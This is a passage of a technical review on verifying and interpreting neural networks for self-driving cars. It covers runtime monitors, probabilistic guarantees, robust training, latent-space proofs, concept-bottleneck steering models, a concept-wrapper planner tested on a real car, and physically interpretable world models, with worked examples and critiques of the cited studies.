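A classifier trained on real images will make mistakes on new ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore weaken the guarantee to a probability of $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of all images that satisfy the condition but that the classifier misses. They also require the network's output to be acceptable on every training image the classifier misses, which engineers can check directly.

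Suppose that 10% of images show right bends and that $\gamma$ is 1%. The guarantee then holds with a probability of 99%. But among a million images, 100,000 show right bends and the classifier misses 10,000 of them, so the proof omits

$$\frac{0.01}{0.10} = 10\%$$

of the bends. The 99% includes 900,000 images without a right bend, to which the requirement never applied.

The figure is even more misleading for rare conditions. If only 1% of images show right bends, a classifier that never outputs "right bend" also has a $\gamma$ of 1%. The solver can then prove any property of right bends, because it has no cases to check, and the guarantee is still 99%. A safety case should therefore state the share of bends that the classifier misses, measured on images outside its training set.

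Like the body-part probes, the classifier can fail on the same images as the network it reads. False alarms are less serious. They don't invalidate a proof, but they make one harder to obtain because the solver has to rule out forbidden outputs for more neuron values.

### After the monitor raises a warning

If the monitor raises a warning on an ordinary road, the recorded ranges were too narrow. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) studied how to widen them without repeating the whole proof. They used a one-tenth-scale car whose network takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and outputs the horizontal position of the next waypoint in it. They recorded ranges just after the convolutional layers, added a margin, let the car drive around its track and widened the ranges whenever an image produced values outside them.

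In the invented network, raising the limit on $n_2$ from 1 to 1.2 lowers the smallest possible $y$ on a right bend from 0 to −0.4, so "far left" remains impossible. The proof fails if the limit is raised to 1.5.

For larger networks, Cheng and Yan store each layer's ranges from the original proof. If the widened inputs still lead to values within the old ranges two layers later, the rest of the old proof still applies. They illustrate this with a small network whose two inputs originally lie between −1 and 1. Raising the upper limit to 1.1 increases the estimated maximum of a later neuron from 12 to 12.4, but an exact solver finds that the true maximum is only 6.2, so the old limit of 12 still holds.

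On the car's networks, checking widened ranges took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original verification time. After small changes to the network's weights, checking took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of several checks that can run in parallel. The properties held each time. The proofs concern real camera images, but these come from a single indoor-scale track, and the proofs apply only while the neuron values stay within the ranges. Engineers also need to look at each new image before widening the ranges, since it may show conditions outside the operational design domain.

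### Training with the bound in the loss

Engineers can train a network to respond less to small changes in its features, instead of proving properties of it after training. *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) starts with a tolerance $\Delta$ around each label. The training loss is zero when the prediction lies within the tolerance and grows outside it. The tolerance can come from a contract between a car maker and its supplier, or from the variation in the labels. Cheng found that two attempts to mark the lane centre on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image commonly differed by 10 pixels.

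He then lets every value in a chosen late layer vary by up to $\kappa$ and calculates an interval $[L, U]$ that contains all resulting outputs. The error for the image is the average distance by which the two ends fall outside the tolerance. If the label is 400 pixels and $\Delta$ is 10, outputs from 390 to 410 are acceptable. For an interval from 396 to 414, the lower end is acceptable and the upper end is 4 pixels too high, so the error is $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$. During training, he squares these errors and averages them over all images.

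If the loss reaches zero, any new image whose late-layer values are within $\kappa$ of those of a training image is guaranteed to produce an output within $\Delta$ of that training image's label. This guarantee applies to real images and needs no separate solver. Cheng notes that it doesn't cover parts of the operational design domain far from the training data, and that the loss never approaches zero in practice. With a nonzero loss, the argument holds only for the training images whose own error is zero. The output can also meet the guarantee and still be wrong if the network gives almost the same features to two roads with different lane centres, because the guarantee only bounds the distance to the training image's label.

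Cheng tested the method on TuSimple, a public lane-detection dataset, with a network that locates the centre of the car's own lane. He trained 20 ordinary networks and continued training the best six with the new loss. He reports that their average performance stayed similar but gives no figures. To compare robustness, he measured how strongly he had to alter an image to move a perfect prediction by 80 pixels. In some of the six networks, many images now required a larger alteration, but at least one network hardly improved. The retrained networks had ten more passes through the data than the originals, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

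### Proofs about reconstructed images

Another approach keeps the whole controller in the proof but replaces the pixels with a short description of the image. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a variational autoencoder on images from the CARLA simulator. Its encoder $E$ compresses a greyscale image of 80 by 64 pixels into a latent state of eight numbers, and its decoder $D$ turns these back into an image. Connecting the decoder to the steering network $F$ gives

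$$H(z) = F(D(z)),$$

which maps the eight numbers $z$ directly to a steering command.

Parameshwaran and Wang specify "images of a right turn" by taking the latent states of images with a right-turn command and enclosing them in a polytope, a many-sided solid in eight dimensions. A verification tool then checks that $H$ steers right everywhere inside it. Two steering networks satisfied all five specifications on clean images, and each check took between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds. With brightness varied by up to 20%, checking the two safety specifications took 0.37 to 0.62 seconds, compared with 3.2 to 5.0 seconds for checks on the pixels. The method also found that the larger network no longer satisfied the rule against steering left in a right turn when brightness varied between 50% and 150%.

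The steering networks stay unchanged, so accuracy again does not drop. However, the guarantee covers only the images that the decoder produces. To extend it to the original images, which themselves come from a simulator, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the steering commands for an original image and its reconstruction differ by at most $\epsilon$. If the proof limits steering to between 0.1 and 0.4 and $\epsilon$ is 0.003, the command for an original image whose latent state lies in the polytope is between 0.097 and 0.403. They aim for an $\epsilon$ of about 1% of the command but do not report the value they achieved.

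The meaning of the regions is also uncertain. The eight numbers have no names, so a region represents "right turn" only because of the steering commands attached to them. The paper describes these commands as recordings of the simulator's autopilot, but its formula groups images by the steering network's own output. Under the formula, an image of a left bend would belong to the "right turn" region if the network wrongly steered right, and the proof would show consistency rather than correct steering.

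### Braking proofs in 2026

These proofs all cover one image at a time, whereas a collision usually results from a sequence of decisions. For a closed-loop proof, researchers need a model that generates the next image from the car's new position. Camera images are still difficult to handle in verification in general, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies work with them directly.

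Researchers disagree about how much variation the image generator should include. Earlier generators took random numbers as an extra input to vary the image. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that these numbers have no physical meaning, so engineers have to allow wide ranges for them, which makes the proven bounds looser. Their generator uses only the physical state, and it narrowed the calculated safety margins by factors of 1.9 to 69 on a simulated braking system and three standard control tasks. But it produces only one image per state, so the proof does not cover the same scene in different light.

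In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep the variation but tie it to physical quantities such as lighting, so a range corresponds to conditions an engineer can name. In their emergency-braking test, a network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a generated image, and a controller brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine for each cell whether the car always stops in time. The first row of the table gives earlier results by Cai and colleagues.

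| Image generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier generator, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed. A cell counts as unsafe if even one starting state in it leads to a failure. The guarantees again hold for generated images. The researchers trained their generator on simulated frames and state that no formal result connects it to a real camera.

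They also measured how the choice of distance network affects the proof. Attention layers are hard for verifiers to bound. The table shows how far the same procedure got with each network on the colour images in about 10 GPU-hours.

| Distance network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
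| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 m |

At nearly the same size and accuracy, the convolutional network allowed more than twice as many proofs as the attention network. The large network more than halved the distance error but allowed only a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional network. Akinwande and colleagues used the convolutional network for their main colour result, so those proofs do not apply to the more accurate network in the original benchmark.

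## Concept layers in steering models and in a test car

Cheng and colleagues needed hand-labelled images for only one concept, the right bend. A steering model that relied on hundreds of concepts would need hundreds of labels for every frame of video. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, avoided this labelling by describing the concepts in words and using a pretrained network to score how well each description fits each frame.

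### Concepts written as phrases

The researchers, from the University of California, San Diego and Toyota, asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list traffic scenarios, first in general and then for topics such as weather and lane changing. They added scene descriptions that people had written for nuScenes, put everything into the form "a photo of ..." and removed duplicates by hand, which left 643 phrases.

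CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions, turns each frame into a vector $u$ and each phrase into a vector $v$. The concept score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a frame with $u = (3, 4)$ scores $3/5 = 0.6$ for a phrase with $v = (1, 0)$ and $(2.4 + 2.4)/5 = 0.96$ for a phrase with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. The second phrase fits the frame better, but no score threshold separates true phrases from false ones.

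The scores for all frames then go to a Longformer, a sequence model that mostly compares each frame with its neighbours, here within a window of eight frames. A small final network outputs either the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead. An adaptive cruise control could use this distance as the gap to keep, though it isn't strictly a command. Both targets come from recordings of human drivers, and all the tests are open-loop. Echterhoff and colleagues hoped the scores would help show whether a change in a driver's gap came from the traffic or from the driver's preference.

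The Longformer also receives the car's previous speeds, steering angles and distances from its sensors, and this information bypasses the concepts. The motorway recordings have four frames per second, so if the gap closes at 2 m/s, the previous distance reading differs from the current distance by only 0.5 m. A model could therefore predict the distance well without using any of the phrases. The study doesn't test the model with the sensor history alone, which would have been the simplest way to check whether the phrases matter.

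### Errors beside unconstrained models

Echterhoff and colleagues used part of Comma2k19, a collection of mostly motorway commutes in California, and 250 scenes from nuScenes. The table gives average absolute errors, with distances in metres. GapFormer is an earlier model for predicting gaps. The other unconstrained models feed the output of a standard image network into the same Longformer.

| Model | Comma2k19 steering | Comma2k19 distance | nuScenes steering | nuScenes distance |
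|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| CLIP images | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| 643 phrases | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet and 643 phrases | 0.37 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 4.80 |

The study calls the concept model competitive, which is fair for predicting distance on Comma2k19, where only GapFormer did better. But its steering error on that dataset was 23 times that of the best unconstrained models, and on nuScenes it ranked in the middle for both tasks. Some baselines are also too weak to be informative. The researchers excluded distances above 70 m, so the ResNet model's average error of 26.5 m means it hardly learned the task.

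The CLIP row is the closest comparison, because the phrase scores are calculated from CLIP's image vector and can't contain more information about the frame than that vector does. They may not contain much less, either. In the two-number example, the first score gives the first coordinate of the image's direction, 0.6, and the second score then gives the other one:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6\,u_2 = 0.96, \qquad u_2 = 0.8.$$

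CLIP's image vector has 512 numbers. If 512 of the 643 phrase vectors are independent, the scores preserve everything about the image vector except its length. The full concept layer is then hardly a bottleneck, and it adds no information that could explain the drop in distance error from 7.95 m to 0.97 m. The error may have dropped because the phrases put the information into a more convenient form, or because the CLIP model trained badly.

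Smaller sets of phrases, drawn at random from the 643, do restrict what gets through:

| Phrases | Comma2k19 steering | Comma2k19 distance | nuScenes steering | nuScenes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| 48 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 4.01 |
| 643 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |

Echterhoff and colleagues consider a set of 100 phrases best. They suggest that the full set contains too many near-duplicates, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk", and details too fine to see in an image 224 pixels wide. *AnyBottle* (2026) similarly found that models using small, selected sets of concepts matched an unconstrained model on most of six general image datasets.

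Individual rows deserve little weight, though. An average error of 0.02 m is smaller than anyone could read off such a small image. The low error may come from the sensor history or from the small test set, which has only 25 of the 250 scenes.

The same caution applies to comparing GPT-3.5's phrases with human-written ones. With 270 phrases from GPT-3.5, the distance error was 0.89 m on Comma2k19 and 2.02 m on nuScenes, about half the error with 270 human-written phrases (1.77 m and 3.93 m). But the random set of 300 phrases did better than GPT-3.5's on Comma2k19 and worse than both sets on nuScenes, so which phrases are used can matter as much as who wrote them.

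In *DRIVE*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained the same design on Comma2k19 and measured a steering error of 2.34 and a distance error of 4.59 m, three to five times the original study's 0.70 and 0.97 m. The two teams may have used different parts of the dataset, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

### Testing whether a score means what its phrase says

Echterhoff and colleagues checked the phrases with human judges. They took 50 short videos per dataset, found the three phrases that most often ranked highest in each, and asked three crowdworkers how many were correct. By majority vote, at least one phrase was correct in 94% of the nuScenes videos and 90% of the Comma2k19 videos. That is a lenient measure. The individual judgements were:

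| Correct phrases out of three | nuScenes | Comma2k19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| One | 30% | 32% |
| Two | 38% | 34% |
| Three | 23% | 19% |

On average, the workers accepted 1.75 of the three phrases (58%) for nuScenes and 1.57 (52%) for Comma2k19. The check covers only the three top-ranked phrases, so it does not count omissions, such as when a video shows a pedestrian but none of the three mentions one.

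To use "a photo of a pedestrian crossing" in a requirement, an engineer would need images that differ only in the pedestrian. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues made such images in CARLA for *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). Their image sets differ in only one property: whether an object is present, how many objects there are, which side an object is on, or which way it faces. For each value of a property, they made 500 images at each of several distances, usually from 5 m to 50 m.

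They used the images to train linear probes on every layer of small networks that answer questions about pictures. From the middle layers of the image encoder onwards, the probes reliably detected whether an object was present. The direction an object faced often had no linear representation, and every property became harder to read with distance. Sometimes a probe could read the property but the network still answered the question wrongly. A phrase score can fail in the same way, because the image vector may encode the pedestrian while the score along the phrase's vector barely changes.

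Suppose the pedestrian phrase scores 0.24 on average for an empty dry road and 0.26 when a pedestrian stands 10 m ahead. If rain alone adds 0.03, an empty wet road scores 0.27, more than the dry road with a pedestrian, so no threshold can separate the roads with pedestrians from those without. The engineer therefore has to vary the pedestrian and the surroundings separately, and repeat the test at each distance that matters.

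Rewording the phrases is another useful check, because synonyms should leave the explanation largely unchanged. Lai and colleagues replaced 10% of the phrases with synonyms and retrained the model. Only 29.5% of its top-ranked concepts stayed the same, and the distance error rose from 4.59 m to 6.25 m. Rewording one phrase can't change CLIP's score for another, so much of this instability probably comes from the retraining. Their method, which penalizes changes in the top concepts and the outputs during training, raised the overlap to 41.5%, so most of the top concepts still changed.

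Even an accurate score may not affect the steering. To test this, the engineer can take the pedestrian score from one image of a pair, insert it into the other and run the sequence model again. The engineer also has to swap the scores for near-duplicate phrases, because the model could otherwise still infer the pedestrian from a dozen of them. Echterhoff and colleagues leave such interventions to future work. *Measuring What Matters* reports that, on a synthetic task, correcting concepts made most models more accurate when the concept set was sound, but could make them less accurate when a language model had produced the set.

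An easier control would replace the driving phrases with irrelevant ones, such as "a photo of a teapot". If the errors stayed the same, the steering model would be using the phrases as arbitrary directions in CLIP's vector space, and their wording would not explain how it steers.

### Labelled explanations for a driver's next manoeuvre

Hand labels at least fix what each concept is supposed to mean. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction*, Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,568 video clips from a set of 17 explanations, such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection". Their Video Concept Bottleneck Model uses road video and a human driver's gaze to predict which of seven manoeuvres the driver is about to make. Its bottleneck has 17 numbers, one per explanation.

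They tested three video networks with and without the concept layer:

| Video network | Manoeuvre accuracy without concepts | With concepts | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 74.8% | 74.1% | 25.3% |
| VideoMAE | 72.5% | 67.0% | 24.2% |
| MViTv2 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

The test set is a tenth of the clips, about 157, so I3D and MViTv2 each lost roughly one clip, and VideoMAE lost about nine. The explanations were poor in every case. A module that groups similar image regions across frames raised the explanations' accuracy to 28.3% for I3D and 31.2% for MViTv2.

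Experiments with the loss weight $\lambda$ show that a model can predict manoeuvres much more accurately than it explains them. With $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the explanations untrained, the model predicted 72.1% of manoeuvres correctly, with an explanation accuracy of 0%. Manoeuvre accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 0.1$, reaching 74.3%, but only 5.7% of the explanations were correct. At $\lambda = 1$, explanation accuracy rose to 30.0% and manoeuvre accuracy fell to 70.4%. So if a model keeps its original accuracy with a layer of 17 named numbers, that is no evidence that the names describe the information in the layer.

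Peng (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, reduced the labelling work by using image-analysis networks to generate the concept labels. Peng added the concept layer to a pretrained driving model and reports accuracy similar to or better than the original model's.

### Adding concepts to a finished planner

None of these models drove a car. The main test of a concept layer on the road comes from MIT and the self-driving company Motional. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) replaced only the last layer of a planner already trained on 80 hours of expert driving. They call the result CW-Net, for concept-wrapper network.

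The original planner receives a list of detected objects and road elements instead of camera images. It generates 146 candidate trajectories, and an encoder $E$ combines each trajectory $\tau_i$ with a summary $h$ of the scene. A final layer then gives the combination a reward, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest reward. CW-Net replaces that final layer with a concept classifier $C$ followed by a new reward layer $R'$:

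$$r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big).$$

Everything up to $E$ stays frozen. Training fits $C$ to the labels for driving situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and fits the whole chain to reproduce the original planner's choice of trajectory. One version has eight concepts and the other has ten.

In closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from real drives, the two planners were almost indistinguishable:

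| Situation | Scenarios | No at-fault collision, original | No at-fault collision, CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Starting from a standstill | 919 | 80.3% | 80.7% |

CW-Net was trained to copy another network and, as one would hope, the concept layer did not reduce driving performance. But CW-Net also inherited the original network's weaknesses, including a collision in nearly a fifth of the starts.

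### What the named scores can carry

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the concept scores. The scores do determine the reward, but it doesn't follow that the concepts they are named after do. For example, two candidate trajectories might both go slowly straight on past a parked car, one leaving 1 m of room and the other 0.3 m. "Close to another vehicle" means within 3 m, so it applies to both, and no other concept distinguishes them. A reward layer that received only whether each concept applied would have to rank the two trajectories equally.

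CW-Net nevertheless made the same choice as the original planner about 94% to 95% of the time. With so many similar candidates and at most ten concepts, that agreement is possible only through leakage.

The concept scores were also inaccurate on held-out data:

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 73% | 93% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
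| Close to pedestrian | 3% | 84% |
| Close to cyclist | 0% | 42% |

The classifier is right one time in five when it reports a stopped vehicle ahead. Kenny and colleagues argue that a concept the planner cannot separate is still useful information, because it points to situations the planner handles badly. A low score can indicate such situations, but it may equally reflect a badly trained classifier, and the display in the car looks the same in both cases.

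### Three events on the test track

The team drove the car on a closed course and in a private lot, with an experienced safety driver and a screen that showed the concept scores as percentages. Three events changed the driver's explanation of what the car was doing.

In one case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score for that concept fell and the car set off again. This supports the explanation that the parked vehicles caused the stops. It provides little evidence about the concept layer, however, because the original planner was driving and the concept classifier only ran alongside it, so the score could not have influenced the decision.

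At another spot, the car always braked next to a traffic cone, and the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place, with nearly the same speed and concept curves, so the cone was not the cause. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, but a trajectory that brakes for some other reason might also raise the score. The classifier scores each trajectory together with the scene, and in the training data, cars approaching a stopped vehicle are usually braking.

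A high concept score can accompany a failure that the concept did not cause. In a fourth phantom-braking event, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" was also high, but further analysis traced the braking to a fault in the component that generates the candidate trajectories. The researchers therefore left the event out of the results.

To test whether a concept caused a decision, an engineer has to change the concept's score and keep the scene the same. Because the planner compares trajectories, the engineer should set the score to the same value for all candidate trajectories. Suppose the reward is half the stopped-vehicle score plus a contribution from the other concepts. Braking has a score of 2.0 and a contribution of 0.2, so its reward is 1.2. Driving on has a score of −1.0 and a contribution of 0.4, so its reward is −0.1, and the car brakes. With the score set to 0 for both, the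 rewards are 0.2 and 0.4 and the car drives on, so the stopped-vehicle score caused the braking. CW-Net's structure makes this test easy, but Kenny and colleagues report changing only the scene, not the scores.

The third event was the most valuable for safety. The car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one, but separate rule-based systems overrode it. Someone watching only the car's behaviour would have concluded that the planner handled cyclists well. The low reading led the engineers to the defect, although it was weak evidence on its own because the concept was unreliable everywhere.

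### A study of explanations, not predictions

Kenny and colleagues then recruited 120 people in the United States for an online study and excluded one for failing the attention checks. Participants watched videos of the three events. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, and the control group read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken explanation. The average was 3.37 with the concept explanations and 5.46 without them, a large and statistically significant difference.

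The paper says that the explanations help people predict the car better, but no participant had to predict anything. The researchers avoided asking about the correct explanation because the question would have been too leading. The question they did ask was also leading, though less so, because someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle has an obvious reason to doubt that a cone made it brake. The explanation also had a significant effect on participants' ratings of the fourth event, in which the displayed concept was not the cause of the car's behavior, so an explanation can influence people even when it is wrong.

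To study prediction, researchers would stop each video before the car acts, ask viewers what the car will do next, and compare their answers with what happened. The videos would need to include events in which the concept score is misleading as well as events in which it helps.

Good predictions would show that people understand the planner, not that the planner meets its requirements. Suppose a requirement states that the planner must stop for a cyclist from 30 km/h. A driver who has learned that the planner ignores cyclists will correctly predict every failure to stop. Such a study could support a safety case's assumption that a supervising driver takes over in time, but engineers would have to measure how quickly ordinary drivers intervene, with and without the display. The result may depend on when explanations appear. *GridDriver* (2026), which showed passengers a planner's reasoning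 during real drives while the planner had no control of the car, notes that late or excessive explanations may be less useful.

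## Predictive models whose internal state is position, speed and angle

The concept layer in Kenny and colleagues' test car could report "close to another vehicle", but not the distance in metres or where the car would be a second later. A runtime monitor needs both to warn of a collision. Some researchers therefore build networks whose latent state holds physical quantities and changes according to equations of motion.

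Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, modify a world model, a network that predicts future observations (here camera images) from past ones and the actions taken. An encoder compresses an image into a latent state, a predictor moves that state forward in time, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Normally a network learns all three parts, and the numbers in the latent state have no assigned physical meaning. Mao and colleagues make some of these numbers represent position, speed and angle, and replace the learned predictor with known equations in which only a few constants, such as a mass or a car's length, are learned. The work first appeared in December 2024, and the team has since revised the design and the experiments.

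### A definition in two parts

Mao and colleagues call a world model physically interpretable if its latent state corresponds to meaningful physical variables and if that state changes over time in a physically consistent way. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, turn this into a formal condition. Let $z$ be the latent state, $\text{dyn}$ the model's update and $\text{dyn}_{phys}$ the true law of motion. There must be a mapping $v$ from the latent state to the smallest set of physical variables that fully describes the motion, such that

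$$v(\text{dyn}(z)) = \text{dyn}_{phys}(v(z)) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Updating the latent state and then converting it to physical units must give the same result as converting it first and then applying the law of motion.

In an invented example, the latent state has two numbers, a position in tens of metres and a speed in metres per second. For $z = (2.0,\ 15)$, the translation $v$ gives 20 m and 15 m/s. After 0.1 s at constant speed, the true position is 21.5 m. If the model updates the state to $(2.15,\ 15)$, $v$ also gives 21.5 m, so the condition holds. If the model updates it to $(2.10,\ 15)$, $v$ gives 21.0 m, which is 0.5 m too low, so the condition fails.

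The equality has to hold exactly for every latent state, which no model with approximate equations will achieve, so a safety case would need a tolerance instead. The equality also doesn't detect every error. If the encoder always places the car 5 m too far forward, the equality still holds, because the law of motion is the same 5 m further along the road. Only the first part of the definition, that the numbers correspond to the real quantities, rules out this error, and engineers have to check this correspondence by measurement.

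### Training on uncertain labels

Exact positions and speeds for every training image are hard to obtain. Sensors such as GPS and radar provide uncertain estimates instead, and Mao and colleagues train on these. They assume only that they can draw samples from the estimate, not that they know its shape. For each image they draw $n = 50$ samples $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ of the physical state and penalise the squared distance between the named part of the latent state, $z_p$, and the samples' mean:

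$$L_{interp} = \Big\| z_p - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \xi_l \Big\|^2.$$

If four samples of a car's speed are 9.6, 10.1, 10.3 and 10.8 m/s, their mean is 10.2 m/s. A network that outputs 10.7 m/s has a squared-error loss of $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The full training loss adds three more terms: the error of the decoded image, the distance between the state forecast by the equations and the mean of the later samples, and a term that regularizes the latent space.

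Training with this loss pushes the network towards predicting the average label of images that look alike. Random label errors cancel out, so the network can become more accurate than any single label, but an error shared by all the labels remains. If the GPS antenna is mounted half a metre from where the engineers think it is, the network learns positions that are half a metre off, and a test that uses the same antenna won't reveal the error.

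The loss also ignores the spread of the samples. Estimates between 9.6 and 10.8 m/s count the same as estimates between 5 and 15 m/s if the means are equal, so the network doesn't learn which of its outputs came from poor labels. Mao and colleagues mention a loss that would compare whole distributions, but they mostly use the mean.

The parameter $\delta$ measures the weakness of the labels. The true value lies in an interval around the samples' mean, and the interval's width is $\delta$ times the variable's full range. For speeds between 0 and 30 m/s and a $\delta$ of 10%, the mean may be wrong by up to 1.5 m/s. In the experiments, the researchers took the true state from a simulator and added artificial errors to it. Real GPS readings among tall buildings can drift in one direction for minutes, which would be a harder test.

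### One encoder or two, continuous or quantised

A one-stage encoder maps the image directly to the latent state, so the same network has to keep the visual details that the decoder needs and ignore them when it computes the position. In a two-stage design, a first network learns only to compress and reconstruct images. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network learns to estimate the physical state from the compressed image. This separates the two tasks, but the second network cannot use any information that the first one drops.

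The other choice is whether the latent values are continuous, meaning they can take any value, or quantised. A quantised design replaces each compressed image with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, which here has 512 entries. This imposes order on the latent space but reduces precision. If the 512 entries evenly covered every combination of position, heading and speed, they could distinguish eight values of each, and speeds up to 20 m/s would fall into bands 2.5 m/s wide.

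Mao and colleagues conclude that the two-stage quantised design gives the most robust and physically plausible states, but the designs rank differently in one of their tests. In that test, they passed the reconstructed images to the controller that normally drives each simulated system and checked whether it still chose the right action. The table shows the error in the action (lower is better) for the Donkey Car, a small racing car, and the share of correct actions for the other two systems.

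| Design | Donkey Car, δ = 0 | Donkey Car, δ = 10% | Lunar Lander, δ = 0 | Lunar Lander, δ = 10% | Cart Pole, δ = 0 | Cart Pole, δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, continuous | 0.12 | 0.15 | 93.0% | 87.1% | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| One-stage, quantised | 0.21 | 0.32 | 85.5% | 78.3% | 95.0% | 87.2% |
| Two-stage, continuous | 0.15 | 0.22 | 86.2% | 80.0% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Two-stage, quantised | 0.15 | 0.19 | 91.5% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 92.5% |

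The one-stage continuous design ranked first every time, although its lead over the two-stage quantised design is small compared with the variation the paper reports. The two findings are compatible, because this test measures what information the image preserves, not whether the position, speed and angle values are correct. For a monitor that reads position and speed, the accuracy of those values matters more than what the image preserves.

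### Three simulated systems

Cart Pole is a cart that has to balance a pole by moving left and right. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft fires its engines to land. Both are standard exercises for learning algorithms, which leaves the Donkey Car as the only road vehicle, and it too ran in simulation. Its named state is the position $(x, y)$, the heading $\theta$ and the speed $v$. With steering angle $\delta_s$, acceleration $a$, time step $\tau$ and a learned length $L$ between the axles, the equations are

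$$x' = x + v\cos\theta\,\tau, \quad y' = y + v\sin\theta\,\tau, \quad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta_s\,\tau, \quad v' = v + a\,\tau.$$

A table in an earlier version of the paper gives, without units, the root mean square error over the state predicted 20 steps ahead for the two-stage quantised design and several alternatives. The team trained with accurate labels and with labels shifted at random by up to 10% of each variable's range.

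| Encoder | Predictor | Cart Pole, no shift | Cart Pole, 10% | Donkey Car, no shift | Donkey Car, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage, continuous | Recurrent network | 7.65 | 8.29 | 1.91 | 11.80 |
| One-stage, continuous | Equations | 2.00 | 2.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| One-stage, quantised | Transformer | 3.13 | 5.34 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Two-stage, quantised | Equations | 0.97 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

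Most of the improvement comes from the bicycle equations. With the same kind of encoder and accurate labels, replacing the recurrent network with these equations cut the Donkey Car's error to about a seventh. Changing the encoder then cut it to a little over a third of that. The equations also made the model much less sensitive to poor labels.

The Cart Pole test favors the method because the supplied equations are the same ones its simulator uses. The Donkey Car equations only approximate their simulator's physics, so that comparison is more relevant to real vehicles, whose physics equations can't capture exactly either. Errors still grew as the models predicted further ahead. With labels shifted by 10%, the Donkey Car's error was 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.30 after 30.

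The first version of the paper measured how well an encoder estimates the state from a single image. In Cart Pole, widening the labels' intervals from 2.5% to 5% and then 10% of the range raised the average position error from 0.87 to 1.71 and then 3.44. The error in the pole's angle also doubled at each step. But the reconstructed images stayed equally good, with a similarity score of 0.992 or 0.993 out of 1. An engineer who judged the model by its images, the usual way to evaluate world models, would have missed the fourfold increase in position error. At 10%, two simpler models estimated the pole's angle slightly better than this early design, and one of them also estimated the position better.

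### Recovered constants

The equations contain constants that training has to find, and Mao and colleagues present their recovery as evidence that the model has learned the real physics. The earlier version gives these values for the two-stage quantised design:

| Constant | Listed as true | Learned, no shift | Learned, 10% shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole mass | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
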